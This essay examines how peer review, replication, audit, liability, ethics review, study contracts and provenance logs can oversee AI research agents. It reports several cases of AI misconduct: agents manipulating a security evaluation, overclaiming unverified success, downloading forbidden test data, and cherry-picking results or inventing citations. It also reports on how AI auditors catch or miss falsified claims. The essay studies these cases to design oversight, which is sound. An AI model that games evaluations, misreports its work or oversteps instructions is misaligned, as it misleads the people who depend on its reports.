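# Institutional Oversight of AI Systems: Peer Review, Replication, Audit, Liability and Reputation

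## How institutions keep researchers in line, and what changes when the researcher is an AI system

Journals send manuscripts to other scientists for review before publishing them, and laboratories sometimes repeat one another's experiments. Universities and government agencies examine a scientist's records when someone alleges fraud, courts can order compensation for harm, and colleagues stop working with people they have caught cheating. Each of these is an institutional check, meaning a standing rule, role or procedure, outside the person or system it applies to, that makes errors or misconduct more likely to be discovered or gives them more serious consequences. Some checks are newer than they seem. *AI Scientists as Engines of Discovery* (2026) dates the first modern scientific journal to 1665, but *Nature* did not require outside refereeing until 1973, according to Mo (2026) in *The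 Age of AI Agents Demands A New Scientific Paradigm*.

These institutions all developed around human beings. Research is now also done by AI agents, which are AI models that use tools in a loop to carry out multi-step work on their own. In *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers*, Gusev and Bernal Neira (2026) gave groups of commercially available agents a topic or a whole field and told them to keep going, but gave them no scientific ideas. Within weeks, the two researchers had more drafts than they could read. People rely every day on researchers they have never met, and whether they can rely on AI agents in the same way depends on why they rely on those researchers.

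### Why people rely on researchers they have never met

Laboratories don't repeat most of each other's experiments, so replication does less to keep researchers in line than many people think. Scientists check some results by repetition and accept many others without checking, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Social Dimensions of Scientific Knowledge* (2002). The philosopher John Hardwig explained in 1985 why they could hardly do otherwise. In a large particle-physics experiment, each group brings a skill that the others lack, so no single participant fully understands the evidence for the final measurement, and each has to trust the others for part of it.

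Machery (2025) argues in *Science Without Trust* that we can take someone's word without trusting them. For Machery, trusting a colleague's report means acting on the assumption that the colleague has good reasons for it, while relying on the report means assuming only that the colleague can report on the basis of good reasons and is trying to. Similarly, baseball managers rely on hitters who miss more often than they hit. Machery considers reliance justified when it rests on cues that actually indicate competence and intention, and allows that the intention may come from self-interest.

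For AI, it is useful to separate competence from intention. Anyone with suitable test problems can measure an agent's competence, but its intentions are harder to assess. Much of the evidence about a human stranger's intentions is circumstantial, because it comes from knowing that the stranger has a career that would end if they were caught cheating.

The philosopher of biology David Hull rested a whole defence of science on that fact in 1988. Scientists who cheat lose their reputation, and with it their grants, collaborations and prizes, so Hull thought the reward structure itself kept reports honest. The trouble is that the threat works only where detection is likely. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the case of Andrew Wakefield, whose 1998 claim of a link between the MMR vaccine and autism took twelve years to debunk. A line of arithmetic makes the point. Suppose cheating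 brings a gain $G$, exposure costs $L$, and the chance of exposure in time is $p$. A purely self-interested researcher stays honest only if

$$pL > G.$$

When replication is rare, $p$ is small and the deterrent is weak even for people. For an actor with nothing to lose, $L$ is zero, so no rate of detection deters it. Detection still helps, because readers can discard bad results.

An older line of thought puts less weight on individual motives. In the 1940s the sociologist Robert Merton described four norms of science, which TheCollector's *4 Groundbreaking Ideas in the Sociology of Science* lists as universalism, communism (the sharing of results), disinterestedness and "organized skepticism" (the community tests claims before accepting them). The philosopher Helen Longino later set out what a community needs for effective criticism: places to voice it, beliefs that change in response to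 it, public standards, and roughly equal intellectual authority, which members can lose by ignoring their critics. On this view, reliability is a property of the community. This is the most hopeful starting point for AI, because a community with working criticism can get sound results from quite unreliable members.

### Five checks, and two kinds of failure

Five checks do most of the work.

- Independent review is judgement of a piece of work by someone who did not produce it and does not gain from its acceptance, and it catches weak methods and unsupported conclusions.
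- Replication tests a claim again with new data or a new implementation and catches results that came from chance or from one laboratory's setup, while a rerun, its cheaper relative, repeats the analysis with the original data and code and catches mistakes in the computation.
- Audit is examination of an organisation's or system's conduct and claims against a stated standard, using access that outsiders lack, and it catches what never appears in a finished paper.
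- Liability makes whoever is legally responsible for a harm pay for it, which deters carelessness.
- Reputation attaches a bad record to its owner and deters conduct that would damage the owner's standing.

Peer review, replication and audit work mainly by finding problems in research. Liability and reputation deter researchers mainly through fear of exposure, so they depend on someone else to find those problems.

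Institutions treat mistakes and fraud very differently. The Office of Research Integrity, which oversees misconduct cases in US health research, defines misconduct as fabrication (making up data or results), falsification (manipulating the research, or changing or omitting data, so that the record misrepresents it) or plagiarism. The definition excludes honest error and differences of opinion. A finding of misconduct also requires that the person acted intentionally, knowingly or recklessly, according to *Research Misconduct*, a summary of the current rules by the law firm Foley & Lardner. Recklessness means indifference to a known risk of fabrication, falsification or plagiarism.

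This test fits an AI agent badly, because it is not clear what would show that a language model knew it was inventing a reference. US funders have so far focused on the person using the agent. Old Dominion University's *NSF has Updated it Research Misconduct guidelines on using AI* reproduces the National Science Foundation's definition for awards from 8 December 2025, under which an individual can commit misconduct directly or through tools, including AI-based ones. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH, 2026) likewise warns grant applicants that references hallucinated by AI tools can raise misconduct concerns. Recklessness will probably be the main basis for misconduct findings in such cases, since few researchers can now claim they didn't know a model might make things up.

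But the intent test may matter less than it seems. The Office of Research Integrity's *Honest Error* (2025), guidance for investigating institutions, recommends asking whether the fault is a single occurrence or part of a pattern, whether an honest mistake of that kind is scientifically plausible, and whether most of the errors pushed the data towards the hypothesis. An investigator can use an agent's records to address all of these questions. If nearly all of an agent's data-cleaning mistakes favour the hypothesis under test, that is a reason to stop using it, whether or not it intended them. The respondent's own conduct is a less useful guide when the respondent is an agent. Mo points out that an agent will answer questions about its work, but the answers may not reflect the process that produced the result.

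### What the checks take for granted

Peer review relies on research being slow to produce. The effort required limited the number of submissions and was a rough signal of quality. Gusev and Bernal Neira's experiment shows how much less effort is now needed. They ran their agents on one machine with $800 a month of subscriptions (more than $15,000 of usage at metered prices) and in a few weeks had material for 45 potential papers and eight proposed experimental programmes. At three working days per item, one person would need about 160 working days, or more than seven months, to check it all. The three days are a guess, probably a low one. The two researchers found no major scientific error in the part they checked, which makes the backlog harder to deal with because nobody can dismiss it as worthless.

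A busy editor also cannot rely on how competent a paper looks. Lovén (2026), in *Institutions for the Post-Scarcity of Judgment*, argues that institutions have long relied on the correlation between competent-looking output and real competence, and that AI breaks it by making plausible work easier to produce faster than it makes that work easier to verify. Mo extrapolates that the gap between output and checking could widen between 250-fold and 30,000-fold in five years. Mo uses the length of task an agent can complete as a proxy for scientific output and assumes that human checking capacity stays flat, so the range is better read as an illustration than a forecast.

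Peer review also assumes, less obviously, that the author has already checked the work and the referee is giving it a second check. Gusev and Bernal Neira argue that when a result took months to produce, people could hardly sign more than they understood, whereas now they can sign far more than they have read, and outsiders can't tell the difference. They conclude that no number of referees can replace the author's missing check. This may be too strong. Their own agents reviewed one another's work, and in one case a later agent audit found that a program for checking mathematical bounds had accepted invalid steps. The agents withdrew a claim of 269 certified bounds out of 289 benchmark models, repaired the program and ended with 203. The audit was a kind of first check, done before any person had read the material, though whether such checks are good enough has to be measured.

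Adding referees helps only if they make different mistakes, but agents that share a model or training data tend to make the same ones, as *Designing Institutions for Autonomous AI* (Törnberg, 2026) warns.

Reputation also depends on a stable identity. A bad record is a penalty only while it stays attached to whoever earned it, and an operator (the person or organisation that runs an agent and can be held to account for it) can quickly copy, replace or reconfigure an agent. In Longino's account, a member who ignores criticism loses standing, but it is not obvious how that would apply to a fresh copy with no memory of the exchange. Good records can become unreliable too, because providers sometimes change a model without notice, and excellent results from a few months ago may have come from a system that no longer exists.

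Finally, the checks depend on the researcher having something to lose, and an AI agent has no career or reputation of its own. Mo gives the risk of loss as the reason people accept human explanations even though nobody can inspect a colleague's brain: a scientist whose explanations prove unreliable loses credibility, the community can exclude a cheat, and colleagues can ask follow-up questions of someone who will suffer for a false answer.

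Human science has never fully met these conditions either. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites work by John Ioannidis and colleagues showing how seldom researchers attempt replications and how long contradicted results persist in the literature. In fairness, any check on AI should be compared with that record.

### What is easier to check in an agent

An agent is in some respects much easier to oversee than a person. An operator can log every instruction, action and output of an agent, whereas no university could record everything a scientist does in a working year. These logs can expose faults that a paper leaves out. Mo reports a study by Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah of two open-source systems that automate research. They found cherry-picked benchmarks, overlap between training and test data, misuse of metrics, and selection of results after the fact. Readers of the final papers could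 easily miss these problems, and detecting them required the logs and the code.

Such logging, which Mo calls the technical substitute for social accountability, is at best a partial substitute. In the inequality above, it raises $p$ but does not change $L$. Logs also record what an agent did but not always why, and a person or another system still has to read them.

Another advantage is that a tester can give the same agent the same task hundreds of times and count the failures. Gusev and Bernal Neira think this kind of measured record is a firmer basis for trust than a reputation, which people rarely check. They have a point, provided the record covers the version now in use and the agent behaves the same way outside the test. The second condition can fail. In July 2026, agents in an OpenAI security evaluation organised efforts to manipulate the evaluation.

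The most novel possibility is to experiment on the institutions themselves. Nobody can run two copies of the chemistry profession under different refereeing rules, but Törnberg proposes running this kind of experiment with AI agents, holding models, tasks and resources roughly constant while varying the rules, so that any difference in outcome comes from the rules. This research programme has not yet produced a body of findings, and rules that work on today's agents may need testing again on their successors.

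| Check | What it needs | What AI changes |
|---|---|---|
| Independent review | Slow production, an author who has checked the work, referees with different blind spots | Output outruns readers, authors can submit work they have not read, and related models share errors |
| Replication and reruns | A full description of the method and a system that stays the same | Agents make reruns cheap, but models change without notice or stay inside the company |
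| Audit | Good records and access to them | Operators can log an agent's every step, while developers control access to their own systems |
| Liability | An identifiable party with something to pay | The agent has no assets, so a person or company has to answer |
| Reputation | A lasting identity and something to lose | Copies and new versions can shed a bad record, though testers can measure error rates directly |

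### The agent and the company behind it

A research actor is anyone or anything that produces research claims. AI adds two quite different actors, the agent and the developer (the company or laboratory that builds the model).

Review, replication and reruns work on an AI agent's output much as they do on a person's, and auditors can examine the agent's logs. Liability and reputation can affect the agent only through the people or organisations responsible for it. Törnberg would hold identifiable human or organisational operators accountable, backed by records of what the agents did and which models they used. Gusev and Bernal Neira point out that naming a responsible person is no safeguard if that person cannot check the claim. But the prospect of a serious penalty for errors could lead operators to release only as much as they can check, which would restore some of the restraint that slow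 production used to provide.

Developers, by contrast, have names, assets and a great deal to lose, so all five checks can in principle apply to them. But outsiders lack access to their models. Gusev and Bernal Neira recount a recent result that shows how much this matters. OpenAI set roughly ten thousand copies of an in-house model to work on the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow, and after 88 hours they had proved that the equations can break down in finite time under a smooth external force. The company made the result public in September 2026. Formalising the proof and checking it in Lean, a program that verifies each logical step, took another 17 hours. Anyone can rerun that kind of check without access to the model.

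A dispute over credit followed. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster, who had been working on the same result, said that OpenAI began its run after word of his progress reached the company. OpenAI said its own investigation had ruled out any influence from the prompts he had typed into Codex, its coding agent. Lean cannot settle that question. Someone independent would have to examine the company's records, and the same is true of much of what a developer says about the safety of its own models.

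## Before work starts: prior approval, declared plans and records

Outsiders can examine a developer's records only if someone kept them, and it is too late to start keeping them once a dispute has begun. Some of the most useful checks on research therefore happen before there are any results. A committee can refuse permission for a project, researchers can commit to a plan, and a laboratory can decide what to log.

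### Ethics boards and biosafety committees

Ethics boards are largely a response to scandal. *Designing an Artificial Intelligence Research Review Committee* (Jordan, 2019) traces them to the experiments of Nazi and Japanese officials, which led to the Nuremberg Code and its demand for voluntary consent. In the United States, the decisive case was the Tuskegee study, in which researchers followed the course of syphilis in a marginalised group for 40 years without outside evaluation or safeguards. The Common Rule of 1991 then set out how boards must review human-subjects research sponsored by any of 18 federal agencies and departments.

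A US board has at least five members from varied backgrounds. One must have no other tie to the institution, and nobody with a conflict of interest may judge a project. The members check whether the researchers have minimised the risks, whether the remaining risks are reasonable given the benefits, and whether subjects are chosen fairly and will give informed consent. A researcher who skips the process can face a misconduct charge or a retraction.

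Biosafety committees grew out of scientists' own worries about recombinant DNA work, which joins genetic material from different sources. In the mid-1970s, researchers called for a voluntary moratorium on this work, and the committees were part of the arrangement that replaced it. Each committee has at least five members, two of them from outside the institution. The committees sort experiments by danger. Buying genetically modified rodents is exempt, but giving a microbe resistance to a drug needs approval from both the committee and the director of the National Institutes of Health if it could make a disease harder to control.

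Ethics boards are inconsistent and take up a lot of staff time. Green, Lowery and colleagues (2006) submitted one low-risk observational study to the boards of 43 US veterans' clinics. One board exempted it, ten gave it a quick review, 31 required a full review and one rejected it as too risky. The approvals took about 4,680 hours of staff time over 19 months. This was only one study in one health system, but every board judged the same protocol, so the differences came from the boards. The benefit of review is much harder to measure, because nobody can count the injuries that a stopped study might have caused. Jordan blames much of the inconsistency on vague definitions of risk, and prefers the biosafety committees' explicit categories as a model for AI.

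### A review committee for AI research

An ordinary ethics board is poorly suited to reviewing AI research. Its job is to protect research subjects, and training a model on public text may involve none. Under the Common Rule, boards are also supposed to disregard the long-range effects of applying a study's findings, but most worries about AI concern those effects.

Jordan's alternative is a local committee with at least seven human members, including AI experts and someone from outside the institution. A named institutional official would be responsible for it. The committee would judge only the risk and type of harm, not the quality of the methods or the overall value of AI. Projects would fall into four risk groups. Game software that adapts to a player is in group 1, autocorrect is in group 2 because it might erode people's ability to write, and self-replicating superintelligence is in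 group 4. Researchers would only have to notify the local committee of group 1 work. Group 4 projects, and any system deployed without a reliable way to shut it down, would also go to a federal committee.

The principle of matching scrutiny to danger applies to AI better than the categories do. The same general-purpose model can correct spelling or run a laboratory's experiments, and its developer may not know what it can do until after training. A single approval at the outset would therefore miss many dangers. Medical research offers a better precedent. The Declaration of Helsinki gives ethics committees the right to monitor ongoing studies and requires their approval for any change to the protocol.

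Stanford University has tried a form of prior approval for AI grants. Bernstein and colleagues (2021), in *Ethics and Society Review*, describe a panel that asked applicants to explain how their project might harm society and what they would do about it. The university released no money until the panel had finished, which gave the panel leverage over the researchers. The panel handled 41 proposals in its first year, and 58% of the researchers surveyed said the process had influenced their project's design, though these self-reports are weak evidence that it reduced harm.

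A large company can fund its own research without a review panel's approval. In 2014 Facebook and Cornell researchers published an experiment that had altered the news feeds of 689,003 users to see whether emotions spread. Cornell's review board had decided the work was outside its remit because Facebook had collected the data, and the journal later noted that a private company had no obligation to follow the Common Rule. Companies can set up their own ethics boards, but they can also ignore them. In 2022 the police-equipment maker Axon announced plans for a Taser-armed drone after most of its AI ethics board had voted against a pilot. Nine board members resigned, and Axon paused the project only after a public outcry.

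So a committee for AI companies needs a law, a contract or a funder to give it authority. Jordan thinks the federal tier would need explicit authority from Congress, and warns that review boards can also fail if powerful interests capture them, their membership is stacked or they lack investigators. Even a well-run committee would struggle to keep up with AI agents. Pratt (2026), in *Symposium*, thinks an agent could plausibly generate and test dozens or hundreds of hypotheses in a day, which is more often than any committee can meet. A committee could instead approve a detailed plan and use software to check whether the agent follows it.

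### Preregistration and registered reports

Human researchers already make such plans. In preregistration, they deposit a dated document stating their hypothesis, data and analysis before they see the results. They can still explore the data afterwards, but readers can tell which findings they predicted and which they found later. The weakness is that someone has to compare the paper with the plan.

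A registered report goes further, because the journal reviews the plan and agrees to publish the study whatever the result, so researchers no longer need a positive finding to get published. Scheel, Schijen and Lakens (2021) compared 71 registered reports in psychology with 152 ordinary papers. Results supported the first hypothesis in 96% of the ordinary papers and 44% of the registered reports. Part of that gap may come from what people choose to register, since many of the registered reports were replications of findings that someone may have doubted. But a 96% success rate is hard to believe for honest guesses about human behaviour, so most of the difference probably comes from selective publication and flexible analysis.

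### Study contracts for AI agents

An agent makes many more small choices than a person would write into a preregistration, and it can change a setting without anyone noticing. Waks and Glocker (2026), in *What Output-Only Review Cannot Verify*, propose a stricter version called a study contract. The approved version $v$ of a contract has eight parts:

$$C_v = (Q, D, A, M, R, O, H, \Pi).$$

Here $Q$ is the question and the widest claim the study may support, $D$ identifies the data, $A$ lists the methods under comparison, and $M$ gives the metrics and decision rules. $R$ is the list of expected runs, and $O$ is the evidence each claim requires. $H$ records who has authority and what they have approved, and $\Pi$ is the adaptation policy, which sets out the changes an agent may make on its own as results come in.

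When a person approves the contract, software computes a digest of it, a short fingerprint that changes if the text changes. Any later edit voids the approval. If the contract lists 24 runs and 20 succeed, the final accounts must cover all 24, and repeating a failed run does not add to the total. A study that lacks data from a second hospital may support a claim about its own benchmark but not one about hospitals in general. An agent can draft all of this, but only a person who has proved their identity outside the chat can approve it.

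Waks and Glocker answer the objection that research needs to adapt by proposing that a contract fix the policy for making changes, $\Pi$, and leave the exact steps open. An agent may stop early or search a wider range of settings if $\Pi$ allows it, and anything beyond that needs an amendment or counts as exploration. Their software so far enforces only a small part of this, mainly the rules on retries. *Bringing analytic rigor to agentic AI for science* (2026) sets out a similar contract for brain-imaging research. Its example allows an agent three cycles of work, within fixed limits on time and computing, and stops the agent when it makes no progress or a human needs to step in.

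Waks and Glocker built eight pairs of study packages to test what a reviewer misses without the contract. Each pair had one clean package and one with a planted methodological fault. They showed the packages one at a time to 18 AI judges from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. When a fault left a visible contradiction, such as two methods trained with unequal budgets, 16 to 18 of the judges flagged it. When the fault was an omission, almost none did. Two judges flagged an undeclared split between training and test data, and one flagged a missing results file. A simple program that had the contract caught all eight faults.

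The comparison favors the program, as Waks and Glocker acknowledge, because it had both the contract and a rule written for the particular fault. The judges had neither and were told to abstain if they lacked evidence. No judge declared a faulty package clean, but the judges also abstained on 63 of the 144 clean cases. Eight examples the researchers made themselves can't show how often such faults occur in practice.

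The more persuasive part is a piece of logic. Take a package with no file X in it. Under one contract X is essential, and under another it is optional. The package is identical in both cases, so no reviewer, however clever, can tell from the package alone whether the study complied. Waks and Glocker list four things that outputs by themselves cannot establish:

- whether the study that ran was the one somebody authorised;
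- whether the results account for every planned run;
- whether the claim stays within its approved scope;
- whether a person with real authority signed off.

A study can comply with its contract and still produce a false result. An agent rewarded for compliant claims could also propose trivial studies that are easy to complete.

### Checking claims against evidence

A contract is useful only if something compares it with what happened. Chen (2025), in *Evidence-Bound Autonomous Research (EviBound)*, tested this on eight small machine-learning tasks with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, now an old model. When prompts to reflect on and criticise its own work were the only safeguard, the agent claimed success on all eight tasks, but Chen could verify none. In the full system, one gate checked before each task that the agent had specified what evidence it would produce, and another checked afterwards that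 the evidence existed. Seven tasks passed, and the first gate blocked the eighth because its plan contained placeholders instead of real values. The gates added about 8% to the running time.

The figure of zero out of eight is less damning than it looks, because logging was optional in the prompts-only version and some of the work may have been done without leaving a record. Chen's case for the gate before the work is also weaker than the headline numbers make it look. With only the later check in place, two tasks failed, and Chen counts them as hallucinations, but the check had blocked both claims. In those cases, the earlier gate would only have avoided wasted computing. Both gates also test for fairly shallow things, so a badly designed experiment can pass if the run finished, the files exist and, where the plan asks for it, a number falls within a stated range.

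Even so, this kind of automatic check needs few resources and removes a class of false claims that would otherwise take up a reviewer's time. It works because the agent's report and the evidence are in different places.

### What a record has to contain

A provenance record is a log of which model, data, code and instructions produced a result, and in what order. In *Autonomous Research Agents*, Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues (2026) examined 24 systems and found that 83% released code but only 38% released the random seeds or execution traces needed to reconstruct a run. They do not accept a screenshot or a selected transcript as a trace. About two-thirds of the systems disclosed how many attempts they had made and how they chose among them, though a second coder often disagreed with the first on that item.

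For a later reviewer or auditor to do the job properly, the record needs roughly the following.

| What to record | What a checker can do with it |
|---|---|
| Exact model version, settings and dates | Tell whether today's system is the one that produced the result |
| All prompts, human instructions and messages between agents | Separate the agent's choices from those of its users |
| Every tool call and its raw output | Compare the agent's report with what its tools returned |
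| Data source, version, exclusions and split into training and test sets | Look for leaked test data and convenient omissions |
| Code at each step, software environment and random seeds | Rerun the analysis |
| Every planned or attempted run, including failures, and the rule for choosing among them | Count the attempts behind a reported result |
| The approved plan and its dated amendments | See where the work departed from the plan |
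| The named operator and whoever approved the work | Know who must answer questions and correct mistakes |

The operator in the last row should be a person or organisation that had the power to stop the run, and the approval should include a verified identity. An account name or an agent's name isn't enough, because neither identifies someone who can explain a decision or withdraw a paper. A court may later need the operator's name to decide who is liable.

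A log that an agent can edit is no more reliable than the agent's other claims. Google Research's *Science One Framework* describes a system that puts raw evaluation results in a read-only record and ties each factual claim in a paper to a specific file. Such links are needed because, as *Scientist One* reports, papers written by agents routinely contain invented citations and descriptions of methods that do not match the code. A read-only record can still contain false measurements if the agent controls the instrument that produces them.

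### How much a good record helps

Queen, Ciucă and colleagues (2026), in *DiscoveryAgent*, measured directly how much a record helps an auditor. Their research system saves its full state after every step and keeps each version of its code, and a separate AI auditor can read these records but not change them. They took 50 claims from one of the system's reports, altered 25 to make the results look better, and asked the auditor to find the false ones. They scored the auditor with F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and combines the share of flagged claims that were false with the share of false claims that were flagged. The auditor scored 0.965 with the full record and 0.268 with only the report. Flagging every claim would have scored 0.67, so the auditor probably missed most of the false claims when it had only the report.

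The researchers repeated the test on the records of two other systems, and the auditors did worse. One altered report gave a data-coverage figure as 58.7% instead of 44.3%. Only three of six audits caught it, because the summary file only pointed to another file that held the true number. Another report left out a warning that the same data had been used both to choose a model and to evaluate it. All three audits missed this, although the evidence was in the record, scattered across separate experiments. Auditors can evidently miss errors even when the record is complete, if the evidence is hard to find.

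People benefited as well, in a very small trial in which eight reviewers had an hour to find planted errors in a paper. Four had the paper and the code, and found an average of 0.25 errors each. The other four also had the full record and an AI auditor to search it, and found an average of 3.50. The trial can't show how much of the gain came from the record and how much from the AI auditor. More than half of the problems the second group reported matched no planted error, and some of those may have been false alarms.

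These tests measure whether an auditor can catch a report that misdescribes the work. They provide little evidence of whether the work was sound. But an audit of the system's own research found a serious fault. The system had downloaded held-out test data despite instructions to avoid it. The auditor identified the round when this happened. The researchers restored the state saved before that round, blocked the source and resumed from there, which preserved the earlier work.

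One system's log is of limited use to a laboratory that will run many different agents over the years. Pratt's *Symposium* therefore keeps the community's history separate from the agents that write to it. Every entry has a named publisher and a date, and nobody can alter it. A correction is a new entry that identifies the old one and gives the reason for replacing it. Failed experiments and dead ends stay in the record, and authors can cite as evidence only what a publisher has explicitly offered as evidence. A later, more capable agent can then re-examine an earlier agent's reasoning, even after the laboratory has retired that agent.

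Pratt's software checks the form of an entry and leaves readers to judge its quality. The published examples are synthetic, so there is no evidence yet on whether communities reason better with it. Agents typically publish the entries, so a laboratory that adopts the system needs to keep a list of who is responsible for each agent.

### One good result out of forty

An example shows what the plan and the record each contribute. Suppose an agent compares a new training method with an old one in forty independent runs, and the new method is in fact no better. The agent writes up the best run, which has a p-value of 0.03, meaning that a method no better than the old one would do at least this well by luck in 3% of single runs.

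Someone who has only the paper sees one experiment with a respectable result. Rerunning the code with the same random seed doesn't help, because it should produce the same lucky number again. The record shows that there were forty runs, and that changes the calculation. The chance that at least one of them would look this good by luck is

$$1 - (1 - 0.03)^{40} \approx 0.70.$$

A useless method would produce a result like this about 70% of the time, so the result is almost no evidence that the new method works.

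The record may not settle the matter, though, because the operator could reply that 39 of the runs were only debugging. Running forty versions and picking one is also legitimate if the agent chooses using one set of data and then tests its choice once on a set it has never used. In that case the 3% figure stands. A contract written beforehand would show which of these happened, because it would list the runs that count, the rule for choosing among them and the data reserved for the final test.

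Real systems do make this mistake. *The More You Automate, the Less You See* (Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah, 2025) examined two automated research systems. Both could see test results when deciding which experiments to report, and both favoured runs with strong test scores even where the training or validation results were weak. Luo and colleagues then had an AI auditor look for the four kinds of flaw they were studying, including selective reporting. The auditor was right 51% of the time when given only the paper, which is close to chance, and 74% of the time when given the logs and code.

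## Independent review: what human and AI reviewers catch

Most peer reviewers see only the finished paper, so they usually have to assume that the experiments happened as described. The AI auditor did little better than chance when it also had only the paper.

### How peer review works

A journal editor first screens each manuscript and rejects it if it is plainly unsuitable. Otherwise the editor sends it to two or three specialists, usually unpaid, who spend several hours each on it. Each specialist writes a report that lists the paper's weaknesses and recommends acceptance, revision or rejection. The authors revise the paper and answer the criticisms, sometimes over several rounds, and then the editor decides. Gusev and Bernal Neira cite a 2013 study in which the average time from submission to publication was nine to eighteen months, depending on the field.

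Computer scientists publish much of their work at conferences, which review papers on a fixed schedule. NeurIPS, one of the largest machine-learning conferences, received 9,122 papers in 2021. *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary* (Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues, 2023) describes how they were reviewed. More than 8,000 reviewers read the papers without knowing who wrote them, and nearly every paper had at least three reviews. Authors had a week to reply, the reviewers discussed each paper, and senior researchers called area chairs recommended a decision. The conference accepted about a quarter of the papers.

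### How many errors human reviewers find

Researchers can test reviewers by planting known errors in a paper and counting how many each reviewer finds. Godlee and colleagues (1998) took a paper that a general medical journal had accepted, added eight weaknesses and sent it to 420 reviewers. The 221 who replied noticed two on average. Some reviewers had to sign their reports and others stayed anonymous, but this made no difference to how many weaknesses they found. So the risk to a reviewer's reputation, which many people regard as an advantage of human review, did not improve detection in this study.

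William Baxt and colleagues ran a similar test at an emergency-medicine journal in 1998, and their reviewers found about a third of the major errors. *What errors do peer reviewers detect* (Schroter, Black and colleagues, 2008) describes the largest trial, which used 607 reviewers for the *BMJ*. Each reviewer received three papers over several months, each with nine major errors. The average reviewer found 2.58 in the first, 2.71 in the second and 3.0 in the third.

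Training reviewers did little to help. Schroter, Black and colleagues (2004), in *Effects of training on quality of peer review*, found that newly trained reviewers spotted about three major errors, compared with about two for untrained reviewers, but the advantage had disappeared six months later. *Impact of interventions to improve the quality of peer review* pooled four trials and found that training had no effect on the quality of reports, though the trials varied a lot. Longer support didn't help either. Houry, Green and Callaham (2012), in *Does mentoring new peer reviewers improve review quality?*, paired new reviewers with experienced ones for their first three manuscripts, and the new reviewers' later reviews were no better.

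These counts make reviewers look worse than they are, because a reviewer doesn't need to find every error to stop a bad paper. In the 2004 results, 76% of the untrained reviewers recommended rejection. Times Higher Education printed a letter from a reviewer who had taken part in a *BMJ* test with eight planted errors. The reviewer scored three out of eight for listing three fatal flaws, but had correctly told the journal that the paper was unpublishable and had offered to look more closely if the editors wanted.

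In all three *BMJ* papers, the error reviewers found most often was biased randomisation, which can ruin a clinical trial. But fewer than 40% of the reviewers who did not recommend rejection noticed it.

### Two committees, one set of papers

NeurIPS has twice sent about a tenth of its submissions to two separate committees. *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* (Cortes and Lawrence, 2021) describes the first experiment, in 2014, which covered 166 papers. The committees disagreed on 43 of them. One accepted 43 papers and the other 44, but only 22 were on both lists. Beygelzimer and colleagues repeated the experiment in 2021 with 882 papers. The committees disagreed on 23% of them, and half of the papers accepted by one committee were rejected by the other. Committees that accepted papers at random, at the same rate, would have disagreed on about 35%.

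This sounds like a failure to spot errors, but most of it was probably disagreement about merit. The 2021 organisers accepted a paper if either committee wanted it, unless someone had found a fatal flaw, and they rejected only four papers on that ground. Cortes and Lawrence fitted a simple model to the 2014 scores, in which reviewer $j$ gives paper $i$ the score

$$y_{ij} = f_i + b_j + \epsilon_{ij}.$$

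Here $f_i$ is the quality that all reviewers see in the paper, $b_j$ is how generous the reviewer generally is, and $\epsilon_{ij}$ is the reviewer's personal opinion of that paper. The variance of $f$ was 1.28 and that of $\epsilon$ was 1.27, so after the organisers corrected for generosity, about half of the variation in scores came from opinions that other reviewers did not share.

The scores of accepted papers had no detectable relation to the number of citations they later received, but the scores of rejected papers did. Cortes and Lawrence conclude that the process was good at identifying weak papers but bad at picking out strong ones. Citations are a crude measure of quality, but the finding fits the rest of the evidence.

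Törnberg proposes that reviewers of AI-generated research judge whether a claim is sound separately from whether it is important. Soundness is the better place to start automating review, because it often has a right answer to test a reviewer against. Agreement with human committees is a bad test, since the committees barely agree with each other about what to accept. They were even less consistent about ethics. Of the papers that two committees both reviewed in 2021, one committee flagged 23 for ethics review and the other flagged 22, but only three papers were flagged by both.

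### What review prevents

Planted-error trials don't count the mistakes that authors corrected because they knew reviewers would look for them. This effect is hard to measure, but even a modest chance of detection should have some influence. If each of three reviewers had an independent one-in-four chance of noticing a fault, the chance that at least one would notice it is

$$1 - 0.75^3 \approx 0.58.$$

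The real figure is lower because reviewers tend to miss the same things. The deterrent is probably strongest for faults every reviewer knows to check for, and weak for invented data, because reviewers seldom see the raw data.

The consequences of being caught are also mild. Cortes and Lawrence traced where 680 of the papers that NeurIPS rejected in 2014 ended up, more than half of the total. A rejection still delays a human author by months, but an agent can rewrite a paper and submit it elsewhere the same day. Gusev and Bernal Neira cite an estimate that a fully automated conference paper costs about two dollars. Peer review will not deter careless operators unless rejection has consequences for them, such as using up one of a limited number of submissions.

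Review can also skew researchers' priorities. *Treating AI review like the contentious policy design problem it is* (2026) warns that when reviewers reward visible signs of rigour, such as preregistration, researchers put less effort into theory and exploratory work, which earn them no credit. An automated check applied to every submission could have the same effect on a whole field.

### AI reviews compared with human reviews

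Conferences are trying AI reviewers because they are running short of human ones. The main conference of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) received nearly 29,000 papers for 2026, about twice as many as the year before. *Can AI Help Fix Peer Review Instead of Breaking It?* (Verma, 2026) reports that the organisers tripled their reviewing committee to 28,000 people. They also added one clearly labelled AI review to the human reviews of each of the 22,977 papers that went to full review.

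The best-known comparison so far is King and Worthington's *AI Article Reviews Dominate Human Peer Reviews at Their Best* (October 2026). It used 124 papers from a Harvard service that pays outside experts to review drafts before journal submission. The service had produced 134 human reviews, and 88% of the authors who answered a survey rated their reviews high or very high quality. King and Worthington had Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 review the same papers, in one version with the same instructions as the humans and in another with a tailored prompt and web search.

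GPT-5.5, made by OpenAI, then judged each pair of reviews without being told which one AI had written. Language models can favour whichever text comes first, so a review won only if GPT-5.5 preferred it in both orders. Turner (2026), in *AI Reviews Might Beat Human Peer Reviews*, reports that the AI review won every time. Dolan (2026), in *AI-written peer reviews outscored top human experts in blind comparisons*, reports that it won at least 132 of 134 comparisons in a later check with the full manuscript at hand. Three former journal editors each judged ten pairs and chose the AI review in 26 of 30 judgments. The AI reviews also made incorrect claims at about a third of the rate of the human reviews and cited no invented sources.

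Erz (2026), in *Gary King is Wrong About Peer-Review*, collects several objections: nearly all the papers were quantitative, a language model drew up the criteria for the comparison, and the editors may not have been experts in the papers' subjects. Erz still believes language models are excellent at reviewing, and uses them to check drafts before showing the drafts to colleagues. The objections weaken the claim that AI reviewers outperform human ones in every field more than they weaken the finding about incorrect claims.

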